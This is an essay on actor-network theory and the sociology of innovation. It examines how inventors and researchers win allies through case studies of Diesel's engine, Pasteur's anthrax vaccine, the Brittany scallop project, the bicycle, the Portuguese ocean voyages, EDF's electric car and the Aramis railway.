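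The subtlest tactic Latour describes is to lead people from their own goal to supporting research without their noticing the detour. In one of his examples, managers at a car company want a more efficient car. Their researchers persuade them that this means fuel cells, that fuel cells depend on the chemistry of electrodes, and that the way to understand an electrode is to study a single pore in it. By the end, the board sees studying one pore as the direct way to get a new car. A French columnist used the same tactic on his readers in 1871, after Prussia had defeated France. He argued that the Germans had won because their soldiers were healthier, that better science had made them healthier, and that more money had made the science better. He concluded that Frenchmen who wanted revenge should write to their representatives about the science budget.

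In both examples, Latour is interested in whether the audience notices how far it has moved. A board would also want to know whether the steps are true, which Latour's diagram of the drift doesn't show. The researchers have explained the problem well if electrodes are what hold back fuel cells and a single pore is the right place to start, but they have misled their employer if they chose the pore because they like studying pores.

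In the last version, if everything goes well, the maker becomes indispensable and no longer has to persuade anyone. Latour calls this position an obligatory passage point, meaning a place, laboratory or question that others must go through to reach their own goals. People who want a snapshot go to a Kodak dealer, and vets who want to stop anthrax ask Pasteur for vaccine.

### Diesel's engine

Diesel tried most of these methods, and his engine is Latour's most detailed case. Latour's account, which follows the historian Lynwood Bryant, is sound in outline, but he dates Diesel's patent to 1887. The German patent office granted it in February 1893, as the certificate in German History Intersections' *Diesel Engine* shows.

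Diesel traced the idea to a lecture in Munich in 1878. His professor, Carl Linde, said that steam engines turned only 6 to 10 per cent of the heat available in their fuel into work. Linde also explained the French physicist Sadi Carnot's ideal engine, in which gas expands at a constant temperature and turns all the heat it takes in during that stage into work. Diesel wrote in the margin of his notebook that he should study whether this was possible in practice. After years of experiments with ammonia vapour, he settled instead on an engine that would compress air alone until it was much hotter than needed to ignite the fuel. Fuel would then enter gradually, so that expansion would cool the gas about as fast as the burning fuel heated it.

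In 1893 he published this in a short book. Most reviews were devastating, by his own account. He remembered three favourable opinions, from Linde and two other professors, Gustav Zeuner and Moritz Schröter, which greatly influenced the two firms that decided to try the idea. Latour also mentions encouragement from Lord Kelvin, but Diesel does not. On 21 February 1893 the Maschinenfabrik Augsburg, later part of MAN, agreed to build a test engine to Diesel's plans within six months, in return for exclusive rights in southern Germany and sales rights throughout the country. Krupp took the remaining German rights in April, and the firms agreed to share one laboratory and its costs.

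At this stage Diesel had backers and a patent in his own name, but no working engine. He had also found that the engine his theory called for, which burned its fuel at constant temperature, would deliver too little useful power after friction and other mechanical losses. He therefore filed a second patent in 1893 to cover other ways of burning the fuel.

The first engine was ready in July 1893. Diesel had ordered crude oil to fuel it, but the oil was too thick to flow through the pipes, so he switched to petrol and lamp kerosene. The first test, on 10 August, failed. For two years he had only one workman to help him, and he did the drawings, calculations and records himself. Lucian Vogel, a friend from his student days who ran the firm's ice-machine department, supervised the project and never wavered. Heinrich von Buz, the head of the firm, gave it crucial support, according to Douglas Brunt's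 *Rudolf Diesel Cast of Characters*.

Latour describes these years as a series of choices about which allies to keep. Diesel had expected any fuel to ignite at high pressure, but only kerosene did, and only erratically. To mix it properly, he had to blow it in with compressed air, which required large pumps. The pumps made the engine heavy and expensive, and he lost the customers who wanted a small one.

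Diesel disputed the common view that he had used high pressure to ignite the fuel. In a warm engine, he wrote, fuel would ignite at 5 to 15 atmospheres, and he chose 30 to 35 because that range made the best use of the heat. He had a motive for saying so, since engines with self-igniting fuel already existed and he wanted to show that his invention was different. But he was right that higher compression makes an engine more efficient, up to the point where mechanical losses cancel the gain.

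On 17 February 1897 Diesel's engine converted 26.2 per cent of the heat in its fuel into work, compared with about 10 per cent for steam engines, as DieselNet's *Early History of the Diesel Engine* reports. After the public presentation in June, licences sold well. Emanuel Nobel bought the Russian rights in 1898, and Diesel and his partners showed four engines at an exhibition in Munich that summer. According to *Motor 250/400*, an encyclopedia article on the prototype, the licensees expected copies to run well because the original did, but they overlooked the constant, expert care it received in the laboratory in Augsburg. They needed engines that worked in a factory, and when the copies stalled and broke, they sent them back.

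Diesel worked himself into a nervous breakdown promoting his engine, but Latour's report that he went bankrupt is doubtful. Douglas Brunt's *Diesel Research & Photo Gallery* shows a lavish neo-baroque villa built for Diesel in Munich between 1899 and 1901. The bankruptcy story may have started because he was deep in debt when he died in 1913.

The engine that sold without trouble in 1908 took eleven more years of work, much of it by other people. John Lienhard of the University of Houston, who summarises Bryant's research in a broadcast talk, says that the quarrel of 1912 came from Diesel's idea of what inventing is. Diesel regarded his own work from 1893 to 1897 as part of the invention, though outsiders saw it as the ordinary business of turning an idea into hardware. He regarded other engineers' work after 1897 as cleaning up by lesser minds. In a revised version of the talk, Lienhard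 adds that Diesel thought few factories were good enough to build his engine. The quarrel produced four books about the engine's origin, one by Diesel and three that played down his part.

Diesel's 1913 book grew out of his 1912 lecture to the naval architects. He says in the preface that it covers only the period in which the engine originated, not its forerunners or later development. This is a reasonable limit for a book, but it leaves out most of the people who had a claim against him.

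Latour thinks that labels like "invention" and "development" are useless for describing events, because the participants were fighting over the boundary between them. He is right about who got credit for Diesel's engine, but what the engine could do is a separate matter. Bryant (1969), in *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine*, notes that Diesel failed to reach the Carnot ideal, yet his engine came to power most heavy transport. Engineers gave up constant-temperature combustion but still compressed air alone and then injected fuel gradually. So Diesel's critics were too harsh when they said that the engine on sale had little to do with his patent, and Diesel was wrong to treat the later work as minor finishing work.

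### What keeps people interested

The licensees of 1898 were very interested, but they left within a year or two. Latour's explanation is that a group of interested people falls apart unless something ties them together, often a technical detail.

Pasteur persuaded cattle farmers that the cure for anthrax lay in his Paris laboratory. They would have lost interest if he had only been able to show them a bacillus under a microscope. He kept their support with a vaccine, which he made by growing the bacillus until it weakened. According to Latour, the method depended on the temperature of the culture. The bacillus weakened with age at 44°C, but it died at 45°C, and at 41°C it formed spores and was useless. An error of one degree could therefore have lost Pasteur the support of thousands of farmers.

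But the historian Gerald Geison found in Pasteur's notebooks that for the famous public trial on sheep in 1881, Pasteur used a vaccine that his assistant Charles Chamberland had weakened with potassium dichromate. Pasteur let the public think it came from his own method. The vaccinated sheep survived and farmers took up the vaccine, but Pasteur received credit for a method he had not used.

The Bell telephone company faced a similar problem. In the early 1910s it wanted a line from New York to San Francisco, which would make it indispensable to callers nationwide and help it beat its smaller rivals. But voices faded over long distances, and the mechanical repeaters that boosted them were expensive and unreliable. Frank Jewett, a Bell manager with a doctorate in physics, went to his old teacher Robert Millikan, who was studying the electron. An electron is so light that it can follow the rapid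 vibrations of speech far better than a mechanical part. Millikan had no repeater to offer, but he lent Jewett some of his best students.

One of them, Harold Arnold, started from a vacuum tube patented by Lee de Forest, in which a weak signal on one electrode controlled a stronger current between two others. But at high voltage, gas left in the tube made it glow blue. Arnold pumped out much more of the gas, and the tube became a reliable amplifier. The Bell company opened the line in January 1915 with a call from Alexander Graham Bell in New York to his old assistant Thomas Watson in San Francisco. Jewett's recruiting got the physicists into the company, but without a working tube there would have been no line, and the directors would probably have lost interest in physics.

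Latour's principle needs a qualification, because a wrong theory can also recruit many allies. One of his own examples is phrenology, the theory that the bumps on a person's skull reveal his character, which was wrong but kept a large following for decades. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the rising middle class resented the social superiority of the old families, and many took up phrenology because it judged a man without regard to his ancestors. Opponents recruited anatomists of their own, and soon the two sides were arguing about how the cerebellum connects to the rest of the body.

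Farmers know within weeks if a vaccine has failed, because their sheep die. A man told by a phrenologist that his skull shows an honest nature has no such test, and he has a motive to believe it. People can therefore go on for a long time accepting something that appeals to their interests when they cannot easily see it fail.

Makers can also keep people using what they make without improving it. Latour describes a miller who keeps his customers by building a mill whose top turns to face the wind. If this is not enough, Latour adds, the miller can have hand-grinding at home made illegal or rely on fashion. All three make the mill an obligatory passage point, but only the turning top makes it grind more corn, and counting the mill's customers would not show the difference.

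Sometimes an inventor wins support by getting other people to ask for the invention, without changing any product or law. Post-it notes began when a chemist at the American firm 3M made a glue that barely stuck, and a colleague realised that it could mark pages in a hymn book without damaging them. The marketing department saw no market for the notes. As Latour tells it, the inventor gave samples to the company's secretaries and, when they wanted more, told them to ring the marketing department. The tactic depended on the notes being useful, since the secretaries would not otherwise have rung.

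### Translation and diffusion

Deutschlandmuseum's *An innovation in engine construction* summarizes the history of the diesel engine in a few lines. Diesel applied for a patent in 1892, the engineers in Augsburg produced a working engine in January 1897 after much trial and error, and it "soon went into mass production". The summary omits the returned engines and the eleven years of further work.

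Latour calls this way of telling the story the diffusion model. In this model, a good idea spreads by its own force, and society either lets it through or delays it. He thinks the model leads to two further mistakes. If the idea moves by itself, its originator must have given it all its force, so he is seen as a genius who did everything. If it stops, somebody must have resisted it, so the people who declined it look backward or selfish.

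In his own translation model, people move the thing at every stage and usually change it as they go. This explains the diesel engine much better. The engine spread after 1900 because engineers had rebuilt it, and the people who took it up in 1908 had different aims from those who signed contracts in 1893. The model also explains why simple products need large organisations. A Kodak user only had to press a button because Eastman had salesmen, repairers, and machines that made long strips of celluloid film.

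French physicians are Latour's best case against the diffusion model. They showed little interest in Pasteur's work until 1894 and then suddenly became keen. Latour points out that Pasteur's laboratory had been producing vaccines, which prevent disease, and in 1894 it offered a serum against diphtheria, which physicians could use to cure patients. The diffusion model would instead explain the change as stubborn physicians finally accepting the truth.

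But Latour also explains the physicians' earlier coolness by saying that preventive medicine took business away from them. He had just ridiculed diffusionists for this kind of explanation, when they attributed resistance to "vested interests". It is also hard to reconcile with his fourth rule of method, that since the settlement of a controversy is what makes society stable, we cannot use society to explain the settlement. Latour's reason is that people's interests change during a dispute. They do, but the generals wanted to win the war and the farmers wanted to save their animals before any scientist came to them, and his stories would make no sense otherwise.

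Latour doesn't attribute the diffusion model to anyone, and his version of it is easy to refute. Scholars who study how innovations spread had long examined the people who adopt them, and by the early 1980s they were also examining how adopters change the innovations. The part of the model that still holds is the claim that some things take much less effort to spread than others because of what they can do.

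Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895 by posting a short paper and some photographs to colleagues. He took out no patent and gave hardly any public lectures. Within weeks, physicists in Europe and America had repeated his experiments and doctors were using the rays to look at broken bones. Latour could fairly explain why people tried X-rays as an unusually easy case of the first kind of translation, since physicists already owned the necessary tubes and doctors already wanted to see inside the body. But Blondlot's N-rays also had eager recruits, who had laboratories and hoped for cures. X-rays succeeded where N-rays failed because doctors who tried X-rays got pictures of bones, whoever was operating the tube.

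## When the things studied must cooperate too

Röntgen's tubes produced the same rays for everyone who tried them. In the 1970s, three marine biologists in Brittany had a plan that depended on shellfish larvae, which behaved as they hoped one year but not the next. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) tells their story using reports, meeting minutes and about twenty interviews. It became one of the best-known studies in actor-network theory because Callon treated the larvae as recruits in the same way as the fishermen and the scientists.

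French fishermen had been harvesting scallops intensively for only about twenty years. By the early 1970s the stock at Brest had almost gone, after starfish attacks, a run of hard winters and year-round dredging. The stock in the Bay of St Brieuc, on the north coast, was shrinking more slowly. Scallops there lose their coral, the orange roe, in spring and summer. The fishermen believed that customers wanted the coral, so they stayed ashore for half the year.

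The three biologists worked for CNEXO, a French public body for ocean research. On a trip to Japan they had seen growers hang collectors in the sea for scallop larvae to attach to, or "anchor". The young scallops grew there, safe from predators, until the growers spread them on the seabed to harvest two or three years later. In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met in Brest to discuss raising more scallops in France. Nobody knew whether the method would work there, because the French scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species from the Japanese one. The fishermen had seen only the adults that came up in their dredges.

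### Recruiting larvae, fishermen and colleagues

Callon divides what the researchers did next into four stages, which he says can overlap. The first, problematisation, is defining a problem so that other people need you to solve it. The researchers reduced theirs to the question of whether *Pecten maximus* anchors. In their reports, they also set out what everyone else wanted and what stood in the way. The fishermen were making good money and would fish the bay to the last scallop, but the researchers assumed that they understood their long-term interests and would welcome restocking. Scientific colleagues wanted to know more about the species but had no observations of its young in the sea. The scallops, in Callon's deliberately odd phrasing, wanted to survive, and predators were stopping them. Each group could get what it wanted only if somebody found out how larvae anchor, so the question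 became an obligatory passage point.

So far this alliance existed only on paper, and the researchers themselves had written down what the others wanted. They still had to get the others to behave accordingly.

Interessement is Callon's word for the devices that hold an ally in place and cut its ties to rivals. He derives it from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be between. The researchers did this physically with a towline they hung in the bay. It carried fine-meshed bags, each with something inside for larvae to settle on. Water and larvae could enter, but the young scallops could not drift away and starfish could not reach them. The researchers also met the fishermen's delegates many times, showed them graphs of the falling stock and described the Japanese results. At conferences they told other scientists that a review of the literature had turned up almost nothing about scallops. The idea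 of coming between an ally and its rivals fits the larvae better than the scientists, since Callon names no other project competing for the scientists' support.

In the third stage, enrolment, the allies accept their roles. Callon writes that the researchers had to conduct their longest and hardest negotiations with the scallops, which in practice meant trial and error. Four of the first six towlines worked properly until something disturbed them. More larvae anchored in the inner part of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and within five metres of the seabed. Larvae grew more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, which packed too tightly for water to flow through. When lines shifted or collectors rubbed together, the larvae let go.

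The researchers' colleagues bargained before accepting that the species anchors. The claim was debatable, because some collectors had caught nothing and the numbers never reached Japanese levels. The colleagues accepted it on condition that the researchers acknowledge earlier work that had predicted it. Dao, one of the researchers, replied that people tend to speak up once the work is done. The researchers thus gave up some of the credit to get their claim accepted. The fishermen's delegates asked for nothing, watched with amusement, and agreed in advance to accept whatever the specialists concluded.

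Callon's last stage is mobilisation, in which a few representatives come to stand for a whole group. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates for the fishermen, and the people at a conference for the whole discipline. The three researchers took the collectors to Brest and counted the larvae in front of colleagues, which Callon compares to opening ballot boxes in front of scrutineers. They turned the counts into tables and curves, and in November 1974, in an amphitheatre in Brest, they could say that *Pecten maximus* anchors and that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay.

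The comparison with an election obscures a weakness in the evidence. Election officials count the votes on both sides, but a collector holds only the larvae that anchored, and nobody knew how many had drifted past. A hundred larvae are enough to show that the species can anchor, but far too few to show that it will do so every year in the numbers needed to restock a bay. "*Pecten maximus* anchors" could mean either, and the scientists in Brest had evidence only for the weaker claim.

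### The empty collectors

The researchers put their collectors out again in the following years, but the collectors came up empty. The researchers blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Callon describes the larvae as dissidents who had betrayed the few that were supposed to represent them.

Meanwhile, the scallops from the first year had been growing on the seabed, in an area the researchers had protected with a belt of concrete. One Christmas Eve, within two years of the first catch of larvae, a crowd of fishermen went in and dredged them up. The delegates had committed the fishermen to a long-term plan, but most of the men had never agreed to it themselves. Callon acknowledges in a note that they had consented only in the sense that they did not interrupt the talks.

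He attributes the raid to temptation, citing Keynes on people who would rather satisfy an immediate desire than wait for a hypothetical reward. But even a patient fisherman had a reason to join in, because he would save no scallops by staying in port if the other boats were going to dredge the reserve anyway. The researchers may have been right that the average fisherman had a long-term interest in the stock, but no single boat could protect that interest.

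By this time scientific colleagues, the director of the laboratory and the organisations funding the experiment were sceptical. Callon ends his account with the researchers redesigning the collectors and beginning a large campaign to educate the fishermen and get them to choose other representatives.

### Why Callon uses one vocabulary

Words like "dissident" and "betrayed" follow from Callon's rule of generalised symmetry, which requires an observer to describe people and things in the same vocabulary. Callon thought that Bloor and other sociologists of science were even-handed about scientific beliefs but exempted their own claims from the same doubt. They treated a biologist's opinion about larvae as only one side's opinion, because nature was uncertain, but used their own views about classes and interests as the explanation, as if society were known. Yet sociologists disagree about classes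 and interests at least as much as biologists do about larvae.

Callon has good reason to be careful, because what the fishermen wanted was one of the things in doubt in the scallop story. A sociologist who began by declaring that the fishermen wanted to conserve the stock would have made the same mistake as the three researchers. Callon therefore allows himself any vocabulary he likes, as long as he does not change it when he moves from nets to delegates. He claims only that the resulting story is "no more, but no less valid, than any other".

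To head off the obvious complaint, he writes in a note that readers should not suppose scallops have motives, because his account does not depend on what causes their behaviour, whether genes, a divine plan or anything else. He uses "actor" in the sense of "actant", a term he and Latour took from the semiotician A. J. Greimas. According to *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, British readers too often assumed that an actor was an individual agent.

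Under the theory, a claim or a machine needs allies, but because of symmetry they do not have to be people. Summaries tend to leave this out. New Left Review's *Latour's Metamorphosis*, for example, explains that a scientific dissenter can succeed only by recruiting others, and lists researchers, funders and publics. In Callon's study, the larvae belong on that list too. Anyone who uses the theory to show that a researcher, human or AI, must win people over has to add an argument about which allies the particular result requires, since the theory also allows instruments and formal proofs to be allies.

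Callon blurs the difference between people's cooperation and the larvae's behavior when he writes that scallops, fishermen and colleagues were equally important for establishing that larvae anchor. The fishermen had to leave the towlines alone, but the larvae would have anchored or drifted whatever the fishermen's delegates thought of the project. The fishermen mattered much more to the restocking, which they could ruin in one night.

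### Who can say what scallops do?

The best-known attack on symmetry came from the British sociologists of science Collins and Yearley (1992) in *Epistemological chicken*. The title refers to the game in which players dare one another to stay in the road as a car approaches. Collins and Yearley thought their colleagues had been competing similarly over how much they were prepared to doubt, and that Callon and Latour had gone too far. They wanted sociologists to doubt scientists' accounts of nature but treat the social world as real enough to use in explanations.

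*Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes Harry Collins's earlier rule that sociologists should proceed as if nature had no influence on what people perceive. A sociologist who follows this rule can describe how the scientists in Brest came to agree without mentioning scallops. Callon includes the scallops in his explanation, since his researchers lost their supporters after the larvae stopped anchoring. But marine biologists are the people with the expertise to say that the larvae stopped. Callon must either rely on them, which gives scientists back the authority to say what nature does, or offer his own opinion, which nobody has a reason to accept because he is not an expert on scallops. Collins and Yearley concluded that Callon's account, despite its unusual vocabulary, was an old-fashioned history of science, in which the facts of nature help explain what happened.

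Callon is open to this objection. He labels the talk of currents and disease as the researchers' interpretation but reports the empty collectors as fact, even though he knew about them from the researchers' documents and from interviews. The objection is weaker than it looks in this case, because anyone who hauls up a line can see that a bag has no scallops in it, even if it takes a specialist to say why the larvae did not settle.

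Callon and Latour (1992) answered Collins and Yearley in the same volume, *Science as Practice and Culture*, with *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* They said their critics placed every explanation on a line between nature and society, so that any step away from society looked like a surrender to nature. They wanted to abandon that line. In their view, people arrive at a settled nature and a settled society together, by building networks like the one the three researchers tried to build, so neither can explain the other. They also denied that following scallops meant accepting the scientists' version of them, because scientists in the middle of a controversy have no single version. They called their programme "the only way out of the quandary" in which Collins and Yearley had put themselves. Collins and Yearley were not persuaded, and replied in a further chapter, "Journey into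 Space".

Callon and Latour's reply works for the first half of the scallop story. To describe how three men became spokesmen for a species, Callon does not need to know whether they were right about it. But he also wants to describe how they lost that position, and for that he needs to know that the nets were empty. Calling nature an outcome of the process does not explain how he knows this.

Collins's rule has trouble explaining the same event. In November 1974 the researchers had the agreement of the scientists at the conference, the delegates' consent and money for the experiment, and their careers depended on full collectors. If only persuasion and interest had shaped their reports, we would expect them to keep reporting larvae, as Blondlot kept reporting N-rays. Instead, they reported that the collectors were empty, and the simplest explanation is that this was true.

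### Pasteur's microbes

Simon Schaffer, a historian of science at Cambridge, raised a related objection in "The Eighteenth Brumaire of Bruno Latour" (1991), an essay on Latour's *The Pasteurization of France*. In that book, microbes act alongside hygienists, doctors and farmers. Schaffer accused Latour of hylozoism, the doctrine that matter is alive, for attributing purposes and a will to things that have none.

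The charge is partly about style, and Callon answers that part in his note about genes and divine plans. Schaffer's worry as a historian is harder to answer. Pasteur's experiments were open to interpretation, and rivals such as Koch disputed them. A historian who treats the microbes as Pasteur's allies no longer has to show how Pasteur got an ambiguous experiment to count as a success, and ends up describing the microbes as Pasteur did.

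The anthrax vaccine shows how this can go wrong. Latour treats the bacillus that Pasteur weakened by heat as the ally that kept the farmers on Pasteur's side, but the sheep in the public trial of 1881 received Chamberland's chemically weakened vaccine. Crediting the heat-weakened bacillus with winning over the audience at that trial repeats what Pasteur wanted the public to believe. The vaccine the sheep received did protect them and belongs in the explanation, but Geison had to read Pasteur's notebooks to establish which vaccine it was.

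Some of the blame may belong to Latour's readers. Demeulenaere and Lallier (2024) looked at the many studies of people and microbes that cite the Pasteur book as a founding text. They found that these studies often treat microbes as having a fixed nature of their own, which seems to them to conflict with what Latour wrote. In his account, what a microbe is depends on what scientists have managed to make it do. He therefore isn't open to the charge that he simply believes in little agents, but Schaffer's question of who reports what the microbe did remains.

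### When the larvae do not anchor

The shared vocabulary fails at the end of Callon's own account. Both the larvae and the fishermen have become dissidents, so the researchers change the equipment for the larvae and start an education campaign for the fishermen. They could reason with the fishermen, who could understand a promise and break it, but they could not persuade a larva or be deceived by one. "Negotiation" describes both relationships only if it means no more than adjusting one's plans to what the other does.

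This difference limits what human supporters can do when the things studied do not behave as hoped. The researchers' allies in 1974 had given them money, access to the bay and a scientific consensus, but none of this brought larvae into the bags the next year. The support could pay for another attempt with different equipment, as the Augsburg firm did for Diesel, which is valuable when the first method is close to working. It could also have protected the scallops that did grow, if the delegates had been able to speak for the fishermen. The restocking failed once because the larvae did not anchor and once because the fishermen did not wait, and better persuasion could have prevented only the second failure.

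One case can't show how often projects fail in each way, and Callon chose to tell this one from the researchers' side. The outcome is also hard to judge. By the early 1980s, he says, there was certified knowledge about the scallops, a community of specialists, and an organised group of fishermen with privileges to defend. In 1984 the fishermen earned about £25,000 after expenses for five hours' work a week over six months. Callon attributes this to the alliances he describes, but he does not say how much of the money came from restocking. Fishermen who can limit who fishes, and for how long, may also earn well from a wild stock.

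The fishermen at Brest, where the stock had collapsed first, found another way to get young scallops. From the 1980s, a hatchery at Le Tinduff raised larvae in tanks and supplied the young for restocking. Everyone had to work out how many larvae would settle on bags hung in the sea only as long as nobody had a better source of young scallops.

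## How users and sponsors decide the fate of a machine

In Brittany, a collector that came up empty was a failure to everyone, but the users of a machine that people buy may want such different things that one group considers it a success and another a failure.

Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist of science, and Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch engineer turned sociologist, built an approach on this point. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they proposed to study machines as Bloor's followers studied beliefs, by looking to society for the causes of their acceptance or rejection. Their approach became known as the social construction of technology, and their main example was the bicycle.

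### The bicycle

On the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals carried the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel. A wheel 56 inches in diameter covered about 176 inches, or 4.5 metres, per turn. A faster bicycle needed a bigger wheel, and the rider had to sit almost on top of it, where a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars.

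Pinch and Bijker ask which groups of people attached a meaning to the machine, and what problem each group had with it. Athletic young men rode it for sport, partly because it was dangerous. Women and older men thought it unsafe, and women also had to ride in long skirts and faced moral objections to riding at all. Pinch and Bijker call this variety of meanings "interpretative flexibility". They use "closure" for the end of the argument, when the groups stop seeing a problem.

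A chain removed the need for a big wheel. With twice as many teeth on the pedal cog as on the rear one, a 28-inch wheel turns twice for each turn of the pedals and covers as much ground as a 56-inch wheel that turns once. But small wheels shook the rider more. In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, patented an air-filled tyre that softened the ride. Racing cyclists did not mind the shaking, and many people thought the tyre ugly. Spectators laughed when it first appeared on a racetrack, but stopped when its riders won, and soon no serious racer used anything else. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition, because racers accepted a solution to vibration as a solution to a different problem, how to go faster. According to Rosen's summary of their account in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, it took nineteen years for people to take low wheels, rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped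 frame and air tyres for granted.

The cycling historian Nick Clayton later complained that they had relied on poor secondary histories. The details of the story are therefore less certain than its fame suggests, but its main point does not depend on them. Racers chose speed as the test, but the physical properties of the tyres determined which was fastest. An air tyre gives way over small bumps that would lift a solid tyre and its rider, so it wastes less energy on a rough surface. Dunlop's tyre was already fast when people were laughing at it. Its supporters had to get it into a race, and after that they had little persuading to do.

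### Portuguese ships

A racing cyclist can swap a tyre and keep the rest of the bicycle, but other designs depend on many things that have to fit together from the start. In 1291 two brothers from Genoa, Ugolino and Vadino Vivaldi, set out in galleys to reach India by ocean, and nobody heard from them again. Law asks in *Technology and Heterogeneous Engineering* (1987) why the Portuguese succeeded two centuries later.

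A galley was long and low, and its many rowers needed so much food and water that it had to land often and could carry little cargo. This was tolerable in the Mediterranean, with its many ports, but not in the Atlantic. Wind and current carried sailing ships south along the African coast but opposed them on the way home. Portuguese sailors learned to steer north-west, away from land, until they met westerly winds that took them back. This manoeuvre, called the *volta*, needed a hull that could stand the open sea, sails that could use winds from several directions, a compass, and a crew willing to lose sight of the coast, and each of these was of little use without the others.

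Sailors far from land also needed to know their latitude. In the 1480s King John II had experts turn astronomy into rules that sailors could follow. A sailor north of the sun measured its height above the horizon at noon, subtracted it from 90 degrees, and added that day's figure from a table of the sun's position north or south of the equator.

Law calls this kind of work heterogeneous engineering, which means joining very different elements, such as winds, hulls, sailors and merchants, into one design, even though any of them may break away. In a companion paper, *On the Methods of Long Distance Control*, Law (1986) argues that Lisbon could act at a distance only because its ships, documents and crews stayed intact and obedient on the voyage.

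The Vivaldis probably died because their galleys were unsuited to the ocean, and richer patrons would only have provided more ships of the same kind. Vasco da Gama's ships reached the Indian port of Calicut in 1498, but the ruler's officials laughed at his gifts, and the Muslim merchants who dominated the trade did not want a competitor. A better diplomat with better presents might have done more. The next Portuguese fleet bombarded the town. Law can accurately describe the guns as another way to keep the system together, but this stretches the idea of gaining allies to include bombarding people who refuse.

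### The French electric car

In the early 1970s, engineers at Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, planned to replace the petrol car with an electric one, the VEL. *Society in the Making* (Callon, 1987) calls them "engineer-sociologists" because their plan included a theory of French society. They thought protest movements were turning people against pollution, noise and the car as a mark of status, so consumers would accept a slower, plainer car. Improved lead batteries would first power public transport, and better batteries and fuel cells would later bring private cars up to 90 kilometres an hour. The electrical firm CGE would develop the motor and batteries. Ministries would subsidise towns that adopted electric vehicles. Renault, which wanted to be the biggest carmaker in Europe, would assemble chassis and make bodies.

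A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. Hydrogen gives up electrons at one electrode, and they pass through the motor to the other electrode, where oxygen takes them up. The reactions need a catalyst to speed them up. Platinum worked well but cost too much for an ordinary car, so the plan depended on somebody finding a cheap substitute.

For three years, hardly anyone argued with EDF. Renault knew little about electrochemistry, so it started work on its own electric car and paid outside laboratories for advice. At first the laboratories' electrochemists confirmed EDF's forecasts, and then the rise in oil prices made petrol cars more expensive to run. But the cheap catalysts quickly became contaminated and ruined the fuel cells. Callon writes that the catalysts "refused to play their part", applying the same rule he used when he called the scallop larvae dissidents.

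Renault then refused its part in the project. Its engineers argued that the zinc/air battery, another of EDF's hopes, depended on a few enthusiastic researchers at CGE and would need service stations all over the country to change the used electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside the battery. They also said that carmakers could easily reduce pollution from petrol cars, that towns could buy better buses, and that the protests had died down. Within a few months nobody believed in the VEL.

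Callon gives the catalysts and Renault equal standing, but his account suggests that the order of events mattered. Renault kept quiet while the fuel cell looked feasible and attacked EDF's plan once it no longer did. EDF could hardly have recruited better, since experts, ministries and public opinion were on its side and Renault, its main opponent, was working on its idea. More support might have paid for a longer search for a catalyst, but it could not have guaranteed that one would be found.

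Callon also uses the case to compare two French sociologists. EDF's forecast resembled the work of Alain Touraine, who thought that social movements were carrying France into a post-industrial age, while Renault's resembled that of Pierre Bourdieu, who thought that people use what they buy to mark their rank. Callon calls success in the market the engineers' "test of truth", but says that Bourdieu was right by luck, because a cheap catalyst might have reversed the result. If so, the market was a poor test of either theory. We also don't know whether drivers would have accepted a slow, plain car, because EDF never got far enough to offer them one. Electric cars eventually sold in large numbers with lithium-ion batteries, after Tesla made fast and expensive ones that people were proud to own, which fits Bourdieu's theory.

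### Aramis

Aramis was a plan for an automated railway in Paris that would take passengers to their destinations without changing trains. Small driverless cars would travel together like a train, with electronic sensors instead of mechanical links keeping them a short distance apart. At a junction, each car could leave the group and take its own route. The engineering company Matra worked on it from about 1970 with the RATP, the Paris transport authority. They tested prototypes near Orly airport and built a test site in the south of Paris in the 1980s. The backers abandoned the project in November 1987.

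Latour studied the project's end for the RATP and wrote it up as a detective story, *Aramis, or the Love of Technology* (1992 in French). In the book, a professor and a young engineer ask who killed Aramis. The people they interview blame the cost, the technology, the politicians, Matra or the RATP, and their explanations contradict one another. Nobody seems to have made a clear decision to end the project.

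Latour argues that Aramis failed because nobody loved it enough to keep changing it. The ministers and the proposed route changed, and the world's fair that would have given the line a purpose was cancelled, but the central idea of electronic coupling stayed almost the same from the early 1970s. The engineers treated it as a technical problem to solve before they dealt with the city. The partners kept their doubts to themselves, so they never had the arguments that might have produced a compromise. Latour contrasts Aramis with VAL, a simpler driverless metro that Matra built in Lille. VAL opened in 1983 and still runs. It had a determined local sponsor, and its makers adapted it to the city.

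The failure of the device is hard to separate from the failure of its support. The coupling was difficult to engineer, but the prototypes showed that small cars could follow one another without touching. No one had shown that a whole network of them would run reliably at a price Paris would pay. The sponsors stayed largely because none wanted to be the first to withdraw. Franker negotiation could not have helped EDF with its catalysts, but it could have helped here. It might also have shown that Paris did not need Aramis, because cars that can separate at junctions are valuable only on a network with many branches, and an ordinary automatic train is enough for a single line. If the engineers had given up the coupling to please everyone, they would have ended up with something like VAL, so Latour's advice might have saved the project by replacing Aramis with a different machine.

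### Advice to innovators

Akrich, Callon and Latour (1988) drew practical lessons for managers from such cases in *A quoi tient le succès des innovations*, translated as *The Key to Success in Innovation*. They first warn against hindsight. By 1988 everybody could explain why the VEL had failed, but in the early 1970s some experts on catalysts thought a cheap one was within reach, while others expected that finding one would first take long research in solid-state physics.

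The article's best-known advice is that adopting an innovation means adapting it. Akrich had followed French manufacturers who designed lighting kits for African villages, each with a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent tube. To stop users from damaging the kits, the designers fixed the length of the wires, sealed the battery in with its regulator, and chose connectors that fitted nothing else. In some places the wire was too short for the panel to go on the roof, and a panel on the ground needed a fence to keep cattle away. Local electricians knew alternating current, but the kit ran on direct current. Shops did not stock the tube, and a broken kit had to go back to a manufacturer thousands of kilometres away.

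People were keen on the kits at first but then lost interest, and the engineers blamed the users for it. One kit installed in a mosque was very popular. Mosques could have spread the kits widely, but mosques needed more power, more tubes and wires of adjustable length.

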